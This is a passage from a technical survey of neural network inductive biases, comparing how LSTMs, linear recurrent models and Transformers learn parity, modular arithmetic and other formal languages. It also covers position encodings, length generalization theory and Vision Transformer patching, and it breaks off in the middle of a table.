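An LSTM can also count. If both gates stay at 1 and the candidate is +1 for one symbol and −1 for another, the cell holds the difference between the two counts. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) places the LSTM between two classes of counting machine in computational power, and notes that the GRU, a simplified LSTM, cannot count this way.

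### How many examples state tracking takes

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured this match most thoroughly in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. The phrase "induction bias" likens the step-by-step update to the induction step of a mathematical proof. In their first task, the network adds up a list of numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. They varied m from 2 to 100 and the maximum length from 5 to 30. In the second task, each symbol is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network has to work out the result of applying them in sequence, so order matters, unlike in addition.

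For each setting they looked for N*, the smallest training set from which a network learns the task. At each candidate size they trained up to 15 networks, covering three step sizes and five random starts, and counted the size as sufficient if at least one reached near-zero loss on new sequences of the same lengths. They narrowed down the size in a search of up to 20 rounds, starting from at most 16 million examples. The study took over 200,000 training runs. N* describes the best of up to 15 attempts rather than a typical one, but the criterion is the same for every architecture.

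They compared a one-layer LSTM with a six-layer Transformer of the GPT-2 design. Each has about 4.7 million weights, not counting the parts that convert symbols to and from lists of numbers. The third network was a one-layer dense state-space model, a recurrent network whose update is linear: h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t−1}, where each symbol x has its own full table of numbers A_x. To compute parity, the table for 0 could leave two numbers unchanged and the table for 1 could swap them.

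They also varied the training format. Take the list 2 1 0 3 4 with modulus 5, whose running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. In the answer-only format, the only target is the final 0. In the chain-of-thought format, the network reads the whole list and then outputs all five totals. In the aligned format, it outputs each total as soon as it reads the corresponding number. The table shows N* for parity when the training set mixes lengths from 2 to 20.

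| Training format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Chain of thought | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Aligned | about 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

With answers only, the Transformer failed even when the training set held nearly all of the 2.1 million bitstrings of these lengths. With lengths up to 10 it succeeded, but needed 549 of the 2,044 possible strings, while the LSTM needed 21.

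Short strings helped the recurrent networks most. The LSTM needed only 13 examples for lengths up to 20 when the training set used up the shortest strings before adding longer ones, but 252 when every string had length 20. This makes sense if the network is learning a single update rule, because the label of a two-bit string depends on only two updates.

The two step-by-step formats contain the same totals, but their order affects how many examples each model needs. With modulus 5 and lengths up to 20, the Transformer needed about 1,700 examples in the chain-of-thought format and 2 million in the aligned one. The LSTM needed 68,100 in the chain-of-thought format and 80 in the aligned one. In the chain-of-thought format, a Transformer can look up the total it has just written and the next number in the list, so each step is one small addition. The test also supplied the correct earlier totals,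 so an early mistake could not affect later ones. In the aligned format, the Transformer has to add up everything so far in one pass. An LSTM already holds the running total when an aligned answer is due, but in the chain-of-thought format it has to remember the entire list until the end.

In the aligned format, the dense state-space model needed close to the minimum number of examples. With the shortest sequences first and lengths up to 20, N* was 4 for modulus 2, 25 for modulus 5, 101 for modulus 10 and 225 for modulus 15. An addition table for modulus m has m² entries, so the model needed about one example per entry.

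Ebrahimi and colleagues then measured whether learning one length helps with another. They trained a separate network for each length, added up the examples those networks needed, and divided the total by the number a single network needed to learn all the lengths. A result above 1 means that learning the lengths together takes fewer examples than learning them separately. For addition modulo 5, the LSTM and the dense state-space model scored well above 1 in the answer-only and aligned formats, and about 1 with chain of thought. The Transformer scored about 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it scored 0.28, so one Transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate Transformers combined. The pattern was the same on the permutation task, and for Transformers based on two newer designs, Llama 3 and Pythia.

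The models that shared across lengths also generalized to longer sequences. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the Transformers performed at chance in every format. LSTMs trained in the aligned format made no errors for any modulus up to 20. Answer-only LSTMs were less reliable. On parity, those trained on mixed lengths up to 5, 10 and 20 generalized, but the one trained on lengths up to 30 performed at chance.

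The LSTM also had trouble with larger tables. When trained only on final answers, it never learned addition modulo 5 beyond length 10, and it didn't learn addition modulo 20 at any length. Its inductive bias suited the task but didn't make up for having only one label, at the end of a long chain of unlabeled steps.

### Eighteen formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings, such as all bitstrings with an odd number of ones. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 18 languages to decide whether a string belongs to a given language. They compared simple RNNs, LSTMs and Transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights. The 10,000 training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. Half of the strings outside a language were random, and the other half were made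 by applying a few random edits to strings in the language, which makes them much harder to reject.

Butoi and colleagues tried to separate the rules an architecture tends to learn from those it can express at all. Many rules agree on strings of up to 40 symbols but differ on longer ones. To measure inductive bias, they gave the networks no information about longer strings and averaged the accuracy of ten runs. To measure expressive power, they used a validation set with strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to lower the step size, when to stop training and which weights to keep. The networks did not train on these validation strings. For this measure, they reported the best of 40 runs.

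| Language | Bias: Transformer / RNN / LSTM | Best run: Transformer / RNN / LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: an odd number of ones | 56 / 71 / 90% | 60 / 100 / 100% |
| Modular arithmetic: a sum and its result modulo 5 | 69 / 100 / 98% | 88 / 100 / 100% |
| Repeat 01: only 01, over and over | 72 / 97 / 97% | 86 / 100 / 100% |
| Even pairs: first and last bit equal | 99 / 60 / 83% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
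| Majority: more ones than zeros | 97 / 90 / 95% | 100 / 95 / 100% |
| Marked copy: a string, a marker, the same string | 63 / 76 / 69% | 86 / 95 / 95% |

The even-pairs row shows why the separation is useful. All three architectures can learn this language perfectly, but without a hint about longer strings, the Transformer learns the right rule far more reliably. The answer depends only on the first and last bits, which a Transformer can attend to directly, while a recurrent network has to carry the first bit through the rest of the string. The LSTM does this better than the simple RNN, probably because of its cell state. Parity is the opposite case because it depends on every bit. Attention averages over many positions, so changing one bit has little effect on the Transformer's output.

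The LSTM's average accuracy on parity is 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Eight perfect runs and two at chance would produce those figures, so the average probably reflects how often training finds the rule rather than how accurately a typical network applies it.

The "best run" figures still come from training, so a low figure does not prove that no suitable weights exist. They also overstate what a network has learned on languages such as marked copy, where it can reject most random strings just by checking their format. None of the architectures got a perfect score on any language that requires copying, reversing or sorting.

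Memory explains part of that, because checking whether the second half of a string repeats the first requires storing the first half, and no fixed number of states is enough for strings of every length. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports the same boundary on an older set of 15 tasks in which the network writes out an answer. Among runs that fit their training lengths, 12 of 19 LSTM runs and none of 19 Transformer runs also worked on much longer strings. All 12 were on tasks that a finite automaton can solve.

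An LSTM can fail at a task that needs only a few states. In cycle navigation, the network follows steps to the left and right around a ring of five positions and reports where it ends up. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), LSTMs scored 100% on parity and modular arithmetic but only 57% to 62% on cycle navigation, which simple RNNs solved perfectly.

### Tasks that require recall

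An older comparison shows a weakness of a fixed-size state, though its numbers need careful reading. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) tested networks on two bitstring tasks. In Bit Memory, the network reads five strings of 1,000 bits each, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the original. In Bit XOR, it reads two strings of five bits and has to output whether the bits differ at each position. A three-layer LSTM trained in full scored 60.9% on Bit Memory and 50.1% on Bit XOR, while Transformers scored 100% on both.

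Bit Memory and Bit XOR are recall tasks. In Bit Memory, the LSTM may need any of the five strings later, so it has to fit all 5,000 bits into 2,304 cell values. In Bit XOR, each comparison is only a two-bit parity, but one of the two bits arrived five steps earlier, so the network has to store the first string in order and retrieve one bit at a time. A Transformer can attend directly to the right position, and Lu and colleagues observed theirs doing this.

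Limited memory can't explain the XOR score, though, because there are only 32 possible first strings and an LSTM of this size has ample room for them. Guessing would also score about 50.1%, so the LSTM evidently learned nothing. Lu and colleagues used one step size for all their LSTMs, and a different one might have worked. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three step sizes, and their LSTMs did learn to recall five bits in order, which the chain-of-thought format for parity requires. Those LSTMs needed 20 examples at length 5, but 37,100 for mixed lengths up to 30. This steep growth is better evidence of a recall problem than the XOR score is.

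Lu and colleagues also tested networks whose main layers stayed frozen at their random starting weights, so that training changed only the input and output layers and a few other settings. A frozen three-layer LSTM scored 50.9% on Bit Memory and 50.0% on XOR. To make the comparison with Transformers fairer, they built a 12-layer version with two features that Transformers have. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so that information can bypass the layer. Positional embeddings add numbers to each symbol to mark its position in the sequence.

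With both features, accuracy on Bit Memory rose to 75.0%, close to the 75.8% of a frozen random Transformer, while accuracy on XOR stayed at 50.0%, compared with the Transformer's 100%. But the rise on Bit Memory may involve no recall. About half the bits of the damaged copy are visible, so a network that repeats those and guesses the rest gets about 75% right, and residual connections make it easy to repeat the current input.

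The additions clearly did help on images, which the networks read as a sequence of 64 small patches. On handwritten digits, a plain frozen 12-layer LSTM scored 11.7%. Adding residual connections raised this to 70.9%, and adding positional embeddings raised it to 92.5%, slightly above the frozen Transformer. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, the same additions raised the score from 10.8% to 43.5%, still well short of the Transformer's 61.7%. So part of the gap between the frozen networks came from features unrelated to recurrence. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights, the LSTM did slightly better than the Transformer on both sets of images.

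### What newer recurrent networks change

Much of the recent work on recurrent networks addresses their small state. In an LSTM, a state of d numbers needs d × d tables of weights, so doubling the state quadruples the weights that update it. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *M²RNN* that LSTMs fall behind on language mainly because of their small state, not because their update is non-linear. In their tests of retrieving facts from real text, recurrent networks whose state is a list of numbers scored about 20 points lower than two newer designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

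The newer designs use a matrix H as their state. To store a value v under a key k, the network adds the product k vᵀ to H, which adds a copy of v to each row, scaled by the corresponding entry of k. To look up a query q, it computes Hᵀq. If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to k returns exactly v. A 64 × 64 state can hold 64 such pairs before they begin to interfere. This improves recall, but the state has a fixed size, and Mishra and colleagues find that these networks still do worse than Transformers at retrieval.

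Many of these designs also drop the non-linear function between steps, because it makes training slow by forcing an LSTM to finish one step before it starts the next. If the updates are linear, say h ← A₁h + b₁ followed by h ← A₂h + b₂, they combine into h ← A₂A₁h + A₂b₁ + b₂, which has the same form. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs in pairs, and so process 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

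Linear recurrent networks often lose the ability to track state. They can track parity by multiplying a number by −1 each time they read a 1, but many popular designs allow only positive multipliers, which can shrink a number but not flip its sign. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of 128 symbols and tested them on up to 256, counting a sequence as correct only if every answer in it was correct. On parity, Transformers and two designs with positive multipliers scored 0%. Allowing negative multipliers in one of those designs, Mamba, raised its score to 100%, but it still scored 0% on addition modulo 3, which requires a cycle of three states, because flipping a sign gives only two. A design with complex-number multipliers, which can represent a rotation of 120 degrees, solved both tasks.

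The remainder rule for binary numbers is harder than addition modulo 3. Reading a 0 swaps the remainders 1 and 2, reading a 1 swaps 0 and 1, and the order of the swaps matters. On a task of this kind, tracking arrangements of three objects, the complex-number design failed and Mamba with negative multipliers got at most 19%. DeltaProduct, whose update can mix the entries of its state in more general ways, solved the task with one layer.

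Proofs about these limits usually assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which networks with 275 million weights had to track the values of variables through up to 256 updates in training and up to 64,000 in testing. Gated DeltaNet generalized perfectly when variables stayed constant, received new values or had amounts added. Its success with addition was surprising for the version with only positive multipliers, and the paper proves that rounding can produce the kind of repeating cycle that exact arithmetic rules out. When variables also swapped values, the version with negative multipliers generalized to about ten times the training length. Transformers did not generalize reliably on any of these four task levels and did not fully learn the swaps even at the training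 lengths.

Another line of work keeps the non-linear update and gives it a larger memory. *xLSTM* (2024) combines two kinds of cell, one meant for state tracking and one that uses a table as its memory for recall. Mishra and colleagues' M²RNN puts a non-linear update and a table-shaped state into the same layer. A language model with 7 billion weights that alternated M²RNN layers with attention layers predicted text better than a similar model with Gated DeltaNet, and its recurrent state was a third of the size. Because M²RNN layers are slow to train, Mishra and colleagues also tried replacing just one recurrent layer of an existing mixed model with an M²RNN layer, which gave a comparable gain in accuracy.

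## Transformers: attention between all positions, and how position is encoded

An LSTM has to fit everything it may need later into a state of fixed size. The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids that limit by keeping a separate list of numbers for every position in the input and letting each position read from the others. But it gives up the LSTM's step-by-step updates along the input. Each layer updates every list at once, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input's length.

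### Attention, worked by hand

An attention layer turns the numbers x_i at each position i into a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The three weight tables are the same at every position. Position i compares its query with every key, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
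output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the second line is the softmax function.

For d = 4, the dot products of the query (2, 2, 0, 0) with the keys (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and normalizing them gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, the output is 14.2. A query five times as large would put more than 99% of the weight on the first position and output 10.07. A query of zeros would weight all three equally and output their mean, 20. The same layer can therefore look up one item or average them all.

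A Transformer layer runs several such "heads" side by side, then applies a small MLP to each position separately. The layer also has residual connections and layer normalization, which rescales each position's numbers to a standard spread.

In a survey of Transformer designs, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe attention as a fully connected layer whose weights are computed from the input. One attention layer connects any two positions, while a CNN needs many layers to connect distant ones. The layer computes a score for every pair of positions, or a million scores for 1,000 positions. Because the design has few built-in assumptions about the structure of its input, it overfits easily on small datasets.

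### Attention alone ignores order

None of the three formulas uses a position's location in the input. If the input is a matrix X with one row per position, and a permutation matrix P shuffles those rows, then the rows of the queries, keys and values are shuffled in the same way. The weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ, the same weights with rows and columns rearranged. Since PᵀP is the identity, the output AV becomes (PAPᵀ)(PV) = PAV. Rearranging the input therefore rearranges the output in the same way and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. The MLP and the normalization treat each position separately, so a whole stack of layers also has this property.

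On the string 0111, a transformer without position encoding produces the same output u at each 1 and another output z at the 0. On 1110 it produces the same four outputs in a different order. If the network averages over positions before it answers, both strings give (3u + z)/4, so it can't distinguish binary seven from binary fourteen, whatever its weights. Parity and majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros) don't depend on order, so this limitation doesn't affect them.

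### Ways of supplying position

The original Transformer adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each symbol's embedding. Position i gets the pairs sin(ωi), cos(ωi) for a range of frequencies ω, from one radian per position down to about 1/10,000. High-frequency pairs separate neighbours and low-frequency pairs separate distant regions, like the last and first digits of a number. Moving s places along rotates each pair by the angle ωs from any starting position, so a single weight matrix can express "attend s places back", but the network doesn't have to use positions that way. If x_i is the symbol's embedding, p_i is the position code and M is the product W_QᵀW_K, the attention score is proportional to (x_i + p_i)ᵀM(x_j + p_j). This expands into a content term, a position term and two mixed terms, and the network has to learn which of them matter.

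Learned absolute codes replace the formula with one trainable list of numbers per slot, up to some maximum length. They assume even less, since the code for slot 7 starts out no more similar to the code for slot 8 than to the code for slot 400. This suits inputs where every slot has its own meaning, like the sixteen objects written as four-bit strings. It works badly on inputs longer than those in training, because the codes for slots never used in training still hold their random starting values. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoid this by starting each training sequence at a random offset, so that the code for every slot is trained although no sequence is long.

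ALiBi (attention with linear biases) encodes position in the attention scores instead of adding it to the symbols. It subtracts m(i − j) from the score between position i and an earlier position j, where m is a fixed slope for each head. Weights are exponentials of scores, so each further step back multiplies the weight by e^(−m). A symbol ten places back keeps less than 1% of the weight it would otherwise have had if m = 1/2, and 96% if m = 1/256. The penalty is a soft form of locality and is defined at any distance. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) lists ALiBi among the position codes designed with longer inputs in mind.

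Rotary codes turn the queries and keys instead. Split each into pairs of numbers and treat each pair as an arrow in the plane. Before computing scores, rotate the query at position i by the angle iθ and the key at position j by jθ. If R(α) is the table that rotates by α, then R(α)ᵀ = R(−α), and the score for that pair is

(R(iθ)q) · (R(jθ)k) = qᵀR(−iθ)R(jθ)k = qᵀR((j − i)θ)k.

The score depends on positions i and j only through their difference, j − i. For q = k = (1, 0) it is cos((j − i)θ), which is the same for positions 3 and 5 as for positions 103 and 105. The full score sums such terms over all coordinate pairs, each with its own θ. Like convolution, rotary codes build in the assumption that the same relation holds wherever it occurs, but they don't force nearby positions to matter more. Inputs longer than the training sequences can still cause trouble. A coordinate pair with θ = 0.01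 turns by 0.5 radians at distance 50 and by 5 radians at distance 500, an angle that never occurs when training on short sequences.

A two-dimensional rotary code rotates half of the pairs by the row number and the other half by the column number. By the same derivation, the attention score then depends only on the row and column offsets between two cells. If the grid is instead read row by row as a single sequence, the distance to the cell directly below depends on the grid's width. It is 10 places in a grid of width 10 and 30 places in one of width 30. This matters for image patches and for the ARC puzzles, whose grids vary in size.

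A Transformer can work without a position code if it has a causal mask, which language models use anyway. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A head that averages evenly then computes 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 along the string 0111, and 1, 1, 1 and 3/4 along 1110. Its output at the last position is the same for both strings, but the next layer can use the earlier averages, which differ. If every input begins with a start marker, the head gives the marker a weight of exactly 1/i at position i, and later layers can compute i from that.

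### One bit among many

Attention suits tasks whose answer depends on a few positions, as in the even-pairs language, or on an average over the input. A transformer can compute majority by averaging the bits with one head and comparing the result with one half.

Parity depends only on the number of ones, which a head that attends evenly to all bits captures as an average. In a 100-bit string, flipping one bit changes the parity but moves the average by only 0.01. To compute parity from the average, the MLP would have to output "even" at 0.50, "odd" at 0.51, "even" at 0.52 and so on, switching about a hundred times, or about two hundred for 200 bits. Majority needs only one threshold at any length, and most random strings fall some distance from it.

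Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer with hard attention, where each head takes only the value at its highest-scoring position, cannot compute parity on sufficiently long inputs. The proof goes layer by layer, fixing a small fraction of the input bits to values that make the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with input length. Flipping any other remaining bit changes the parity but not the output. The argument does not apply to a rule like "all bits are 1", which a hard-attention head can check by looking for a single 0.

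Ordinary softmax attention gives every position some weight, so it needs a different argument. In a Transformer without layer normalization, changing one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by the length of the string. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, explain that if a rule's answer depends on a single symbol, the network's loss therefore approaches one bit per string as strings get longer, the same as random guessing.

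However, this bound alone doesn't show that a rule is hard for Transformers to learn. It applies equally to the rule "the string starts with 1", which they learn well. The difficulty with that rule is keeping attention on the first position as the string gets longer. If the first position has a score 5 higher than all the others, it gets 94% of the weight among 10 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying all scores by log n, where n is the string length, fixes this. With an original advantage of 2, the first position then gets 99.9% of the weight among 1,000. This scaling doesn't help with parity, because there is no single position to attend to.

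### Representing parity and learning it

Some weights do compute parity, for example by combining bits in pairs. The string 10110100 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 after one layer, where each number is the parity of a pair, then 1, 1, then 0, so the number of ones is even. Each layer only has to fetch a partner at a known distance. Linear recurrent networks combine their steps in the same pairwise way, and the method works for any finite automaton. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient for finite automata in general. They add that the proof concerns which solutions one can construct, not which ones training finds.

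Recognizing parity doesn't require the extra layers. Chiang and Cholak built a Transformer by hand that does it with perfect accuracy, and two layers are enough in principle. The first layer counts the ones and marks the position whose number equals the count, and the second checks whether that position is even or odd. The mark is at one position among n, so its signal has size 1/n, but layer normalization can magnify it.

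*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the learning problem to that magnification. It measures a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of bits, averaged over inputs, that would each change the answer if flipped. For n bits, average sensitivity is n for parity and 1 for "starts with 1", and for majority it grows as √n (roughly 8 when n is 101). A Transformer with high sensitivity must have large weights or a large magnification, and both make its output depend delicately on the exact weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a Transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights ruins its answers once the inputs are long enough. Such solutions are sharp minima, narrow low regions of the loss that gradient descent is unlikely to find.

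To test this, they trained Transformers on four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, ten times each, and kept the runs that succeeded. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority, the first bit and the mean it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss dropped. The theorem covers only very long inputs and Transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the shape of the loss, not how training moves through it.

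The same property appears as a preference when several rules fit the data. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, drew random weights for Transformers and LSTMs and measured the sensitivity of the functions they computed, mostly on 20-bit strings. When the weights were drawn uniformly from a wide range, Transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With standard initial weights, both computed functions of low sensitivity, and the Transformers' were somewhat lower. When the researchers then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, both fitted the labels perfectly, but the Transformers learned much less sensitive functions.

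This preference makes Transformers fail on the parity of a whole string, but it helps them on rules that involve few bits. On tasks such as the parity of 4 fixed bits out of 40, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that Transformers generalized almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the training set but did poorly on new strings. The Transformers kept their advantage when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. The LSTM's advantage on full parity therefore does not extend to parities in general.

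### Which rules carry over to longer inputs

Sensitivity explains the failure on parity but not every failure on longer inputs, some of which involve rules that look very easy. Huang and colleagues give a more complete account using C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations attention can carry out at any input length. At each position, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol, count the positions so far that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes/no answers. A version for Transformers with position codes can also look a fixed distance back and use repeating patterns of positions, such as alternating odd and even.

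In C-RASP, majority is a one-line program that tests whether there are more ones than zeros. To check whether a string contains 01, a program marks each 1 whose left neighbour is a 0, counts the marks and tests whether there is at least one. Huang and colleagues prove that no program computes parity, because C-RASP can count the ones but cannot take the remainder of a count. If every symbol is a 1, a program does exist, because the last position's number equals the count of ones and so gives the parity. When the string also contains zeros, the two numbers differ.

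Huang and colleagues prove that an idealized learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. The learner sees all inputs up to length n/2 and chooses a Transformer that fits them exactly and is close to the simplest that does. Simplicity here includes few layers, small weights and little attention between far-apart positions. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple, and as n grows the training data rule out every wrong one, so from some n onwards the chosen Transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. The theorem does not cover gradient descent on a sample of strings.

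A Transformer can copy a string by lookup if no symbol repeats. After writing "a", it finds the symbol that follows "a" in the original and writes that next. In the string "acab", this lookup is ambiguous because both "c" and "b" follow an "a". No C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings, because all the information it uses from the first half of a string of length 2N fits into a few counts, about log N bits in total, while reproducing that half takes on the order of N bits.

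Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150, using 17 regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognize). They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The Transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a program without position codes, and tested 125 languages. Their networks got position information only from the causal mask and were trained to output the automaton's state after each symbol. Trained on lengths up to 50, they stayed nearly perfect up to length 500 on languages with a program, but their accuracy collapsed soon after 50 on the others. These results come from the best successful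 run for each language, so they show what training can achieve but not how often it does.

The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be. Izzo and colleagues derived the first bounds for Transformers with one or two layers. The required length grows with the size of the weights and, for one layer, with the number of different symbols and the period of the position code. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general, even for programs that nest their counting only two deep, because these programs can encode equations that no algorithm can solve in general.

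That gap produced an apparent counterexample, parity with a limit, where the answer is yes if the number of ones is even and at most 2k. This task has a C-RASP program that lists the cases: zero ones, two, four, and so on up to 2k. Transformers still generalize badly on it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the length of the program. The list has k + 1 entries, while "more than k ones" takes only the log k digits needed to write down k. The paper proves that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size, so it is at most polynomial in k for "more than k ones" but could be exponential in k for limited parity.

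They trained four-layer Transformers on three tasks and tested them on strings two to three times as long as the longest in training.

| Task | Accuracy on the longest strings |
|---|---|
| More than k ones | at least 93.8% for every k from 2 to 64 |
| More than k ones, and more ones than zeros | at least 96.8% for every k from 2 to 64 |
| An even number of ones, at most 2k | 93.1% at k = 4, 84.2% at k = 8, 74.2% at k = 64 |

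The last figure is worse than it looks, because a network that applied the limit correctly and guessed the parity would score about 73% under the sampling scheme that Zetzsche and colleagues describe.

### Remembering the latest write

One of the rules without a C-RASP program needs only one bit of memory. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced this task, called flip-flop language modelling. A sequence consists of the instructions write, ignore and read, each followed by a bit, and the bit after "read" must equal the bit after the latest "write". An LSTM can do this with one cell whose input gate opens only on "write".

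For a Transformer, the task is a lookup, which should suit it, and small Transformers can represent the solution. Trained Transformers get nearly every case right but make sporadic errors, especially when the gap between write and read is unusual. Regularization (training methods that discourage overly complicated solutions) removed some but not all of these errors. A test set with mostly short gaps would reveal few of them.

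The lookup is hard because the head must both distinguish writes from other symbols and pick the latest one. Suppose that a head with ALiBi scores writes 20 higher than other symbols. At a slope of 1/2, forty steps of distance cancel that advantage, and the head begins to read ignored bits instead. At a slope of 1/256, writes stand out much further back, but two writes ten places apart get almost equal weight, so the head blends the current bit with an outdated one. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove related results for softmax attention, which spreads too thinly over long inputs, and for hard attention, which has to rely on differences between position codes that become too small.

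### Writing down intermediate steps

All of these limits assume that the network answers in a single pass. If it writes out the running parity, each step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin prove that for any finite automaton, the sensitivity of each written step stays below a fixed bound at any input length. In their experiments with written steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. This fits the sample counts of Ebrahimi and colleagues, where written steps helped the Transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies the same growth of sensitivity with length beyond parity, in multiplication, in finding a median and in deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph.

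Ebrahimi and colleagues' Transformers did not generalize to longer inputs, even with written steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, trace such failures to copying strings with repeated symbols and finding the latest value of something, two operations that the steps often require. A network that writes running totals has to find its place in a long row of identical-looking bits before every step.

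Choosing a suitable format for the steps can avoid this. For the input 1101, the program by Kraus and colleagues writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating regardless of where the ones are. It stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the input, and the last word is the answer. Each step only compares counts or checks the word just written, so C-RASP can express the whole procedure, although it cannot express parity in one pass.

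Format has its limits too. Kraus and colleagues prove that with a fixed set of symbols and the usual position codes, steps of the C-RASP kind can solve only problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can also solve. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps is probably outside that class. They get past this limit by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem, so that each memory cell has its own marker and copying is unambiguous, and by having the network record changes instead of values. A cell that starts at 0 holds 1 exactly when its log contains more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, so the network can compare counts instead of searching for the latest write. They prove that with both devices, a Transformer can learn to simulate any computer program and generalize to longer runs, again for an idealized learner. In their experiments, Transformers trained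 from scratch failed on longer cases of parity, logical formulas and permutations even with written steps, but markers and change logs improved the results.

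## Image recognition: locality built in and locality learned from data

A Transformer can process an image that has been converted into a sequence of tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which does this with as few changes to the standard Transformer as possible. ViT drops most of a CNN's assumptions about space, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much those assumptions help and whether a network can learn them from data instead.

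### From pixels to 196 tokens

A ViT cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into patches of 16×16, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch contains 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 numbers, and the same table of weights turns every patch into a token. The network adds a learned code for each of the 196 positions, puts an extra token in front to collect information for the final answer, and runs ordinary Transformer layers on the sequence. Using one token per patch instead of one per pixel reduces the number of scores each attention head needs from about 2.5 billion to about 38,000.

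The patch projection in a ViT is a convolution. Each output channel is a 16×16 filter applied with the same weights across the image at a stride of 16 pixels. A ViT therefore shares weights across patches and has a coarse form of locality, because it combines the pixels within each patch first. But the projection is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 16 pixels, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

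After this step, very little of the picture's geometry is built in. Patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, while patches 14 and 15 are neighbours in the sequence but sit at opposite edges of the picture. An untrained ViT has no information about either fact, because its position codes start out random. A CNN has the neighbourhood structure built into every layer. In a ViT, it is used again only during fine-tuning (further training on a new task) with larger images, when Dosovitskiy and colleagues stretch the grid of position codes to fit the extra patches.

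With five labelled images per class, a ViT without position codes scored 61.4% on ImageNet, and one with ordinary learned codes scored 64.2%. Codes based on rows and columns, or on relative distance, did no better than the ordinary ones. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from what the patches contain, although each patch keeps its own pixels in order. Pathfinder would be a very different test, because the answer depends on how distant parts of the image connect.

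### How much data makes up for the missing assumptions

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three labelled image collections of increasing size (ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and Google's in-house JFT-300M), then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues had done the same with a very wide 152-layer ResNet in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). The table compares the networks' accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-B has 86 million weights, ViT-L has 307 million and the ResNet has 928 million.

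| Images in pretraining | ResNet | ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ViT-L, 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.3% | 77.9% | 76.5% |
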